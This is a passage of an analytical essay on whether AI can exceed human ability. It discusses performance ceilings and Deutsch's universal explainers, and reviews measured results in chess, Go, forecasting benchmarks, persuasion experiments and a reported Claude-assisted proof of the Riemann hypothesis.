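| Human muscle, pulling as hard as it can | 30 newtons |
| Hydraulic ram at 350 times atmospheric pressure | 3,500 newtons |
| Strong steel wire, just before it breaks | 200,000 newtons |
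| Carbon nanotubes, theoretical strength | 10 million newtons |

The ram is the fairest comparison because it exerts force actively, like a muscle, while the figures for steel and carbon are loads the material can bear. Energy is hardly an obstacle either, since raising 1,000 tonnes by a metre takes about 2.7 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an electric oven uses in a few hours.

Force has limits, but they are so far above what muscle can exert that they don't affect whether a crane can outlift a person. For example, a cable of that steel, hanging straight down, would break under its own weight at a length of about 26 kilometres.

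Engineers can calculate the limits of strength because physicists know how strongly atoms hold together, but nobody can calculate the greatest possible skill at negotiation in the same way. For many other mental tasks, we at least know what sets the limit, which is enough to answer most of the sceptical reader's examples.

### Tasks with a known best answer

A machine can outperform a competent person at noughts and crosses or addition only by being faster or making fewer mistakes. Making fewer mistakes can matter a great deal when a task has many steps. A bookkeeper who gets 99.9 per cent of additions right has almost no room to improve on a single addition, but has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 of them without an error.

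Checkers (draughts) has a ceiling that took much longer to find. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Checkers has about 500 billion billion positions, and dozens of computers had worked on the proof almost continuously since 1989. Marion Tinsley, widely considered the best human player, lost fewer than ten serious games in a career of about 45 years, so he was already close to the ceiling. A perfect program would never lose to him, but it could beat him only if he made a mistake.

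How close people come to the ceiling can also depend on the size of the problem. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of points. With 20 points there are about 61 million billion possible routes. James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod found in 1996 that people who drew routes by eye on puzzles of 10 and 20 points usually came within a few per cent of the shortest. In 2006, David Applegate and colleagues used computers to find the shortest route through 85,900 points, which nobody could do by eye.

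### Tasks limited by chance or missing information

In the British national lottery, where players choose six numbers out of 59, every ticket has a one in 45,057,474 chance of winning the jackpot, and no amount of intelligence can improve those odds. The only skill is in choosing numbers that few others choose, which makes sharing the prize less likely.

Weather forecasting leaves more room for skill, but measurement errors grow as the forecast runs on. Sotala notes in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that many kinds of prediction take exponentially more measurements to look further ahead. If errors double every day and a half, measuring ten times as accurately extends the forecast by only about five days, and adding another five takes another tenfold improvement.

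In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated how far ahead day-to-day weather can be forecast. Useful forecasts then reached about ten days ahead. Making the initial measurements ten times as accurate would extend that by up to five days. Even more accurate measurements would not extend it further, because tiny disturbances grow very fast. So a superhuman forecaster might be able to predict rain two weeks ahead, but not on a particular afternoon next year.

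Sotala reports that people's geopolitical forecasts are also reasonably accurate only up to about a year ahead, and that their accuracy falls towards chance at three to five years. But the best forecasters in a large tournament were more accurate 300 days ahead than the other participants were 100 days ahead. So most participants were not at the limit of what can be predicted, and there is no particular reason to think the best forecasters were either.

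Practice might not get a machine to the limit either. Sotala cites James Shanteau's (1992) comparison of professions, in which weather forecasters and chess masters perform well but intelligence analysts and parole officers perform badly. A weather forecaster sees the next day whether it rained, while an analyst may never find out who was right. A machine that learned from the same unclear results would have the same problem. Some tasks may therefore allow better performance than the best human's but offer no practical way to learn it.

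### Tasks that people judge

Audiences decide what counts as good make-up or humour. If viewers already can't tell that an actor's wrinkles are fake, a better artist can't make them look more convincing. But the artist could still be faster, and one of Alexander's readers suggested that superhuman make-up would shorten eight-hour sessions in Hollywood to the length of a lunch break. The best comedians seem to have more room to improve, since all of them have bad nights, but nobody has measured how much more. Residents are the audience for a city's design, so a city they couldn't find their way around would be badly designed even if a machine rated the plan as brilliant.

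Motherliness is the hardest item on the list because it is only partly a task. A machine could be more patient than any parent and never need sleep, but a child also wants its own mother, and better performance can't provide that.

Where people judge the work, it may keep improving after they can no longer tell good from better. Pesce (2026), in *Relative Superintelligence*, borrows Steve Yegge's term "discernment horizon" for the level past which no human can verify what a system produces. Pesce's further claim that "superhuman means unverifiable" is too broad, because many results are easier to check than to produce. People can see that a chess program has won without being able to play as well as it does, and anyone who can multiply can check the factors of a large number. The claim is more convincing for legal strategies or historical essays, where expert opinion is often the only test.

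### Open-ended tasks

Mathematics and engineering have no single best answer, but individual problems within them may have limits. For example, using a method that William Shockley and Hans Queisser introduced in 1961, physicists calculate that a solar cell with one light-absorbing layer can turn at most about a third of ordinary sunlight into electricity. The best such cells reach about 29 per cent. Cells that stack several layers and use lenses to concentrate the light have passed 47 per cent, and the limit for that approach is above 80 per cent. Much of engineering consists of replacing a design near its limit with one that has a higher limit.

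Mathematicians sometimes know a limit without knowing whether anyone can reach it. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the method taught in school takes about n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81 in 1969, and later mathematicians reduced it to about 2.37. The exponent can't fall below 2, because the answer has n² entries, but nobody knows whether it can reach 2.

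Genewein and colleagues list broader limits that would apply to any superintelligence. Signals can't travel faster than light, and computing uses energy. Some problems take too long on any computer, and some mathematical questions have no answer that a program could find. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however clever the researchers are. Genewein and colleagues add that we can rarely work out from these limits whether a particular achievement, such as curing ageing, is possible. They still think AI is unlikely to stop improving near the human level, at least if many systems work together.

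### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, accepts that machines could be faster than people and remember more, but denies that they could understand anything people can't. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes his argument from the book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The astronomer Martin Rees had speculated that some aspects of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied that if we lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, just as pencil and paper have for centuries. He considers the claim that part of the world would remain inexplicable to us, however much of either we had, no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

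He gave a fuller version to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Like Hassabis, he holds that a brain can run any program that a computer can, given enough time and memory. If some people lacked the part of the brain responsible for mathematical insight, an artificial device could replace it by exchanging the same electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain. Any faster hardware built for a machine could, in principle, also speed up human thought.

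Patel, in *David Deutsch*, doubted that brains could be expanded so easily. He also asked why, if people can explain anything, more than a fifth of American adults in a literacy survey could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, people differ in what they have learned and want to learn. He compared the adults who failed to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to study. Patel objected that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQs, and Deutsch suggested that adults might treat them alike because of some trait nobody has identified. He offered no evidence for this, but his main argument doesn't depend on it, because people could differ in inborn speed and memory and still all be able to understand the same things eventually.

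A larger problem is that being able to run any program is different from being able to find the right one. Even a laptop could run any program with enough time and memory. Deutsch sees part of this difficulty. He does not equate understanding with computation, and he thinks people are universal because they can keep creating new explanations. But his argument about hardware, that brains can run any program, doesn't establish that people can find every explanation.

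The world might also fall between his two options, fully explicable but with some explanations too long for a person to follow. The proof that classifies all finite simple groups, the building blocks of a branch of algebra, runs to more than 10,000 pages written by about 100 mathematicians, and hardly anyone has read it all. A proof could be a million times longer than that without involving anything supernatural.

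One participant in the online discussion similarly said that in kindergarten he could have learned to follow the rules of logic one at a time, but he would have had no idea why he was following them and couldn't have worked them out again if he forgot them. He accepted that he might understand anything if better hardware gradually became part of his mind, but thought his future self might be unable to explain it to his present self.

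By David Deutsch's standard, a machine could be superhuman at every task on a list without being a general intelligence, so the standard doesn't settle how well machines can perform. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his response to a test that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed for a future GPT-8. Deutsch argued that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, and that no one can test for general intelligence as they would test software.

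### When more speed and memory become a difference in kind

Bostrom, as summarised by Sotala, distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than humans. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter. Bostrom's examples of qualitative differences include animals that can't learn what people can, even after intensive training. Deutsch accepts that the first two forms are possible but rejects the third, at least for understanding.

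Speed alone could make an enormous difference. Suppose a disease depends on how three genes out of 1,000 interact. There are 166,167,000 possible trios. A researcher who spent ten seconds on each would need nearly 53 years without sleep, while a mind a million times faster would finish in 28 minutes. Another 1,000 years' worth of thinking about the results would take it less than nine hours. It would still have to wait for any laboratory experiments.

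Whether a system is superhuman depends on which tools each side is allowed to use. The researcher could check the trios with a computer, and Deutsch would say this proves his point. People who attached faster hardware to their brains might keep up with the machine, but it would still outperform everyone without the hardware.

Because a program's memory can be copied, many copies could together form a collective superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues point out that a copy of a program includes everything the program has learned. A program could be running on a million computers the day after it is trained, whereas a surgeon's training is lost when the surgeon dies. Some of Alexander's readers doubted that having many copies would help much, because large human teams communicate badly. Others replied that the copies would probably communicate better than people do, and that companies already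 achieve things no individual could.

More capacity might also have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence's argument that people develop deep concepts because they communicate so slowly. Someone who can say only a few words a second has to summarise, which requires working out what matters. A machine that can send and receive everything might never need to form such concepts, although models trained on human writing seem to pick up many of them.

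Computers' much greater speed and memory let them play some chess endgames better than any person, but whether their moves have a simple explanation remains in dispute. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven pieces or fewer, and some of the wins take more than 500 moves. A grandmaster can check that every move is legal and see the checkmate at the end, but can find no plan in long stretches of the play. There may be a simple idea behind the moves that nobody has noticed, or there may be no explanation shorter than the enormous search that found them, in which case the computer doesn't understand them either.

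The disagreement about quality therefore bears mainly on whether people could follow and check what a machine does, and has little to do with whether the machine could outperform them.

### Whether "superintelligence" only means better equipment

An essay published online in 2026 argues that researchers should replace the word "superintelligence" with "super-equipped intelligence". It says that researchers explain why machines will surpass us by citing faster processing, larger memories and instant sharing of knowledge, all of which improve the equipment without changing the kind of thinking. Its example is a crane, which lifts as people do but with more power.

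The essay argues against any other kind of thinking on the basis of its author's theory that there are exactly eight ways to resolve conflicting demands. On this theory, more computing power makes a system better at those eight but can't add a ninth. Even if the list is complete, it limits only the number of methods, not how well a system can use them. A list general enough to cover all human thought might also cover much of a chimpanzee's. Humans would then be merely super-equipped chimpanzees, but few people would conclude that humans are no more intelligent than chimpanzees.

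The essay also proposes that a machine's answer is intelligent only if it could, in principle, be explained to people. By this test, a proof that no mathematician could follow would be a failure to communicate. The history of the four-colour theorem counts against this. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. Some mathematicians disliked a proof that nobody could check by hand, but most came to accept it. Each step was simple enough to explain, so the proof might pass the test "in principle", but only because that phrase sets no limit on how long a person could take.

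The essay allows that machines could far outperform people, and it warns that a badly designed system with enough speed and authority could do terrible damage without any new kind of thought. It objects to calling such a system more intelligent. But people call a crane stronger than an arm because it lifts more, whether or not it lifts in a new way.

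## What has been measured above the human level

### Chess

IBM's Deep Blue, which weighed more than a tonne, beat Kasparov at chess in 1997 by 3.5 points to 2.5. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4, a program running on a mobile phone, scored 9.5 points out of 10 in a tournament of strong masters in Buenos Aires.

By then, the best humans had mostly stopped playing the best programs on equal terms. In 2005 Hydra, a machine built to play chess, beat Michael Adams, one of the ten highest-rated players in the world, by 5.5 to 0.5. The next year Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4 to 2. In one of his losses, Kramnik overlooked that Deep Fritz could checkmate him on the next move.

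The highest chess rating any person has reached is 2882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. The leading chess engines are rated above 3600 on a list kept by CCRL, a group of volunteers who play engines against one another. If the gap were 750 points, Elo's formula would give Carlsen about 1.3 points from 100 games against an engine, which is two or three draws and no wins.

Subtracting a human player's Elo rating from an engine's isn't legitimate, because Elo ratings have no fixed zero and the two rating lists have no players in common. Only a few old matches connect the engines to people, and they are too short to determine the gap. Hydra's score against Adams implies that it was about 417 points better, but if Adams had won one of the games he lost, the same formula would have given 191. An engine's rating also depends on its hardware and how much time it is given.

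Chess players can measure a large gap more directly by starting the stronger side without some of its pieces. In 2016 the engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, and gave him a different head start each time, such as an extra pawn. Nakamura drew three and lost one. In 2020 Komodo started without a knight, which is worth about three pawns, against the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon, who won five of the six games. Smerdon was rated well below Nakamura, so Komodo's lead over the best humans was worth more than a pawn but clearly less than a knight.

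Volunteers have since trained versions of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, specifically for games that the engine starts without one of its knights. These versions win most of their blitz games (a few minutes a side) against grandmasters, although grandmasters do better with more time. Part of the improvement comes from the special training, because an ordinary engine chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best reply, and so doesn't favor positions in which a person is likely to go wrong. The head start an engine can give therefore depends on how well it exploits people's mistakes as well as on how well it plays chess.

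The value of an extra knight also depends on the players' skill. It hardly matters between two beginners, because each will soon lose pieces by accident, but it would decide almost every game between two perfect players. Odds games therefore show that the gap is large, but they do not measure it on a scale that applies to other games.

### Go

For centuries, Go players have given the weaker player a head start of extra stones on the board. Amateur ranks are roughly one stone apart. Professionals are much closer in strength, so two stones is a very large gap among them.

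DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, by four games to one in 2016. Around New Year 2017 a later version won 60 fast online games in a row against leading professionals, and in May 2017 it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, by three games to none. All these games were played on equal terms, so they showed that AlphaGo was stronger but gave little indication of how much stronger.

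Other programs have given top professionals a handicap. In January 2018 Fine Art, made by the Chinese company Tencent, gave Ke Jie two stones and won. In December 2019 Lee played two games with a two-stone start against the Korean program HanDol and won one. Three games are too few for a precise figure, but they put the programs of that time roughly two stones above the best professionals.

DeepMind had reported a larger number. It said that the 2017 version of AlphaGo was three stones stronger than the version that beat Lee, and warned that this did not mean it could give Lee three stones. The figure came from games between programs, and a program may be especially good at beating its own earlier versions. (Amateurs have also learned to beat some very strong Go programs by exploiting particular weaknesses.)

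The human standard has also changed. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than five million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, using a strong program to judge each one. Move quality hardly changed for decades, then rose after AlphaGo, and players also tried more moves that nobody had played before in the same position. Because the judge was a program, some of the apparent improvement could be players copying moves that programs rate highly. But programs also win, so copying them is probably a real improvement in Go.

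A claim that a program is "better than the best human" therefore needs to include a date. A Go program that was two stones ahead of the professionals of 2016 would have a smaller lead over professionals who had spent five years studying with it.

### Forecasting

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that chess is a poor guide to most other work. They think few real tasks leave machines as much room to outperform people as chess does, and that on many tasks people are already close to a limit set by chance. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI is Not Normal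 Technology*, a reply to their essay, judged that these predictions were already false or soon would be, and cited the history of chess as a parallel.

The main evidence on forecasting comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in past forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it. The forecasts are probabilities for events that have not happened yet, so no system can have seen the answers in training.

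An early measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred and 0 if not). Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081. Forecasters would get roughly these scores by always giving the actual outcome a probability of 68 per cent and 72 per cent respectively. The institute projected that models would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028.

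AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several language models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the observed one about 41 per cent of the time. The test therefore did not detect a difference, but it does not show that there is none. The institute describes the results as parity rather than outperformance.

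ForecastBench compares systems with the median of the superforecasters' forecasts. A group's median is usually more accurate than most of its members, so a system that matches it has probably passed the typical superforecaster. The median is also closer than a single forecaster to the teams that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

But the superforecasters last took part in 2024. The AI systems answered later questions, and a statistical model estimates how the superforecasters would have done on them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute is comparing improving AI systems with human performance from a single point in time. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions. But the institute agrees that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

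Good Judgment also complained about the questions. Some ask about a published series of numbers, such as a share price, for which a machine can look up decades of data. Others come from prediction markets, where people bet on single events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that in April 2026 superforecasters still led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where higher is better. By July, Cassi's system ranked above them on market questions too.

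Even that may be weaker evidence of judgement than it seems, because forecasters on ForecastBench receive the current market price with each market question and could do quite well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters with the prices they had been given. Of those with enough settled questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly did better after correcting for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

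This is roughly what we would expect if Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the limit, because the best machine, the best people and the market would all score just below it. But all three would also have similar scores if they relied on the same public information and missed the same things. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

A result in September 2026 suggests that AI may be overtaking people at forecasting. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would overtake them in mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

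A single first place among hundreds of entrants is partly luck. Three of the top five places are harder to explain by luck, though how much harder depends on how many of the entrants were machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes such tournaments as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. The entrants are self-selected, and good human forecasters already use AI for their research.

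The same forecaster thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than a person's, but also that judgement matters less than they used to believe. People rely on judgement when a full analysis would take too long, but an AI can do a week's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in the Ethiopian election board's documents, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

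Betting profits are weaker evidence. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This was the sixth-best return in the market's history. Nobody knows how many people with similar methods lost money.

All these questions are about what will happen, but governments more often want to know what would happen if they did something, such as raising a tax. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional forecasts about a year earlier and found AI systems significantly worse at them. The experts it consulted thought AI still trailed the best superforecasters at this kind of forecast.

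The forecasting prediction has not clearly failed. Machines have caught up with trained people on ordinary questions and may be slightly ahead, but nobody has yet shown a meaningful lead. The stronger claim that people hold a lasting advantage would be hard to defend.

### Persuasion

The evidence on who was better is much clearer for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested persuasion on 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

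The researchers tried hard to find people who could win. They ran a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and selected roughly the best tenth. They hired professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics themselves and were paid for about eight hours of research. Top prizes were £1,000.

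The table gives the average change in agreement compared with the control group.

| Persuader | Change (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

No individual human did better than the AI's average either. The highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 points, although the statistical method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, so it may understate how well the best people did. Among participants who began by opposing the statement, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group.

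The coaching was an attempt to repeat what had happened in Go. Forty-three of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. Go professionals have had years to learn from AI, so eight hours of coaching doesn't show that people can't learn from persuasive machines.

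Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages made far more difference. It normally wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to messages of roughly human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way).

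Whether AI is superhuman at persuasion depends on the conditions, much as lifting records depend on whether straps are allowed. AI wins comfortably when each side can write as fast as it is able, but at equal speed and length it ties with some of the best debaters in the world. Bostrom would call this a speed advantage, though the distinction presumably doesn't matter to the people being persuaded.

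The researchers think the number of claims explains most of the gap. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of humans and AIs, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. This is a correlation between group averages, and groups that made more claims also differed in other ways, but the experiment with the slowed-down AI supports the same explanation.

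In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The canvassers in the study had to type, however, whereas they usually work face to face, where a smile or a tone of voice can help. The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which left the AI 1.5 points ahead. After about four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

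Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that none of this tests their prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Agreeing with a policy or giving 20 pence to a children's charity hardly counts as that, so these results don't contradict the prediction if it is read literally. But their reason for it, that trained people are already close to the limit, looks much weaker because an AI outperformed champions by about 50% at a similar task.

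### Mathematics

Mathematicians can usually check an answer even if they couldn't have found it, so mathematics tests can go beyond what any one person can do. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of unpublished problems with definite answers, and Tier 4 is its hardest set. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best model solved about 5 per cent of Tier 4 when Epoch launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent.

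Between those scores, Epoch changed the test by correcting errors that had affected 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and reducing Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The early score may have been too low, because correct solutions are marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. But even if 42 per cent of the original answers had been wrong, a perfect solver could have scored 58 per cent, so the errors explain little of the rise.

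A score of 97.6 per cent doesn't by itself establish that a model is superhuman, since a mathematician wrote each problem and knew the answer. But no single mathematician could solve nearly all of them, because they come from so many fields. In a 2025 competition, Epoch gave 23 problems, mostly easier than Tier 4, to eight teams of strong students and specialists, who had four and a half hours and internet access. The average team solved 19 per cent, and 35 per cent of the problems were solved by at least one team. The teams would surely have done better with weeks instead of hours, so a comparison with people depends heavily on how long the people get.

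Unsolved problems avoid this difficulty, because people have already had as much time as they wanted to work on them. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude.

He released it in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows from the axioms or earlier steps. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, several people have written kernels in different programming languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

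Lean does not check whether the theorem stated in the file is really the Riemann hypothesis, so a mistake in translating the hypothesis into code could result in a valid proof of something much easier. The day after the release, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), two separate tools confirmed that the theorem matched the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the checkers worked on a copy of the proof with no runnable code, so nothing malicious in the original files could interfere.

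Other claims have had less scrutiny. In September, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) reported, with cautious approval, that a famous problem about the equations for the motion of fluids had "apparently been settled". Another claim about the same equations came out on the day of the Riemann proof. Nobody outside the team responsible had checked that claim when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* compared it with the proof.

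The Riemann proof was joint work between the mathematician Alpöge and Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov had used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a series of transformations, and that Claude determined how many the proof needed. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he is not yet an expert in those parts of the argument.

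Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that there is no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. The Riemann proof is consistent with this view, since a person using AI did what nobody had done without it. But the argument becomes less interesting as the person contributes less. For some years after 1997, a strong chess player working with an engine could beat the engine alone. Engines later improved until the player had almost nothing to add, and the pair was then "more intelligent than people" only because of the engine.

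Mathematicians disagree about how much has been achieved. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medalist, was very excited by the proof but a little disappointed that an AI had produced it. He also pointed out that nobody has fully understood the argument so far. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, called the announcement historic in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) but expected that humans would find the proof arduous to understand. It had not decided whether to award the prize.

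The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes the mathematician Eugenia Cheng, who compared the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement in helicopter technology but "nothing to do with mountaineering". A weightlifter might likewise say that lifting a load with a crane has nothing to do with weightlifting. The proof succeeds if the task is to establish whether the hypothesis is true, but by December 2026 nobody had given people an understanding of why it is true.

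The length of a machine's first proof is a poor guide to whether people will ever be able to follow it. The original proof ran to about 17.4 million lines. Within days, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic had used Claude to cut it to 76,000. At 500 lines a day, a person would need 95 years to absorb the first version and about five months to absorb the second.

### How the result is decided

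In chess, the rules determine who won, and a gap as large as the one between engines and people shows up within a few games. Forecasters have to wait for events, and luck obscures small differences between them, so a machine can pass people at forecasting without anyone being sure when it happened. If one forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.01 on average, and the difference on a single question typically varies by about 0.1 either way, it would take around 400 questions to be reasonably confident that the lead was real.

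The persuasion experiments measured how far people's opinions moved, which doesn't require anyone to be a good judge of arguments. When participants did have to judge whether their partner had lied or made things up, they were bad at it. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt they had been deceived. Their ratings would therefore have been a very poor measure of how accurately a persuader informed them.

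Much other work has no better test than such ratings. In the newsletter that reported the shorter Riemann proof, thezvi also calls AI remarkably bad at writing. Many readers would agree and others would not, and they have no test like a chess game or the Lean kernel to settle it. A critic can at least point to bad sentences, but past the discernment horizon that Pesce described, experts might fail to recognise an improvement, or might praise something that was merely longer and more confident.

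When a task has a clear result, a machine's lead is easier to measure and also easier to create, because developers can train a system on millions of games or proofs if a computer can mark each attempt. The measured cases are therefore not a fair sample of what people do with their minds, and machines are probably further ahead on them than on tasks that nobody knows how to mark.

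## Tests that would tell the two views apart

Both views can explain a machine that beats the best people at chess, persuasion and mathematics. On the single-scale view, the machine is further along the line, while on the bundle view, its developers have improved several separate abilities. To choose between the views, we need cases where their predictions differ. Few people hold either view in its extreme form, since Alexander's line is fuzzy and nobody denies that some abilities go together. The useful tests therefore measure how well a single number predicts a machine's performance across different abilities.

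### Predicting results on unfamiliar tasks

One test is to predict how a model will do on a new task from its results on a hundred others. If minds lie on a single scale, the model's overall ability and the task's difficulty are enough to make the prediction. If intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, the prediction will be much more accurate if it uses the model's level on each ability and how much of each the task requires.

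Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, built such profiles. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, covering abilities such as logical reasoning, branches of knowledge such as social science, and features such as length. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more". In a well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on all 18 scales, plus a nineteenth for how hard the answer is to guess. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed closely with those of five people.

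For each of 15 language models, the researchers then trained a small program to predict from the ratings which questions the model would get right. They scored the program on how often it gave a question the model got right a higher chance than one the model got wrong. Guessing would score 50%, and so would using the model's overall accuracy, because that gives every question the same chance.

The supplement to the later version in *Nature* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) adds the most relevant comparison. GPT-4o rated each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, and a program made predictions from that rating alone. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each method put in the right order. "New benchmarks" means the program had seen no questions from that benchmark.

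| What the program used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 84 | 81 | 75 |
| One difficulty rating | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Only how unusual, long and guessable the question is | 74 | 70 | 64 |
| The full text, read by a specially trained language model | 84 | 79 | 69 |

The full profile beat the single rating in every column, as the bundle view predicts. But its lead was 11 points on familiar tasks and only 5 on new benchmarks, the study's closest approximation to unseen kinds of task.

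The profile's lead also depended on the type of model. On new benchmarks, the profile scored about 77 and the single rating about 68 for the nine ordinary language models. For the six reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, the scores were about 70 and 69, and the single rating did slightly better for two of them. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker predictions for strong models partly to a shortage of very hard questions.

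The comparison favoured the profile in two ways. The five-point difficulty rating is crude, and a finer measure might have predicted better. Some of the profile's ratings also describe the format of the question, so part of its success has little to do with abilities. Even without the ratings for unusualness, length and guessability, though, the profile scored 73 on new benchmarks.

Six well-chosen ratings did almost as well as all 19 on new benchmarks (74 against 75), so a handful seems to predict most of what the full profile can. That is more ratings than a strict single scale allows, but far fewer than we would need if every ability were separate.

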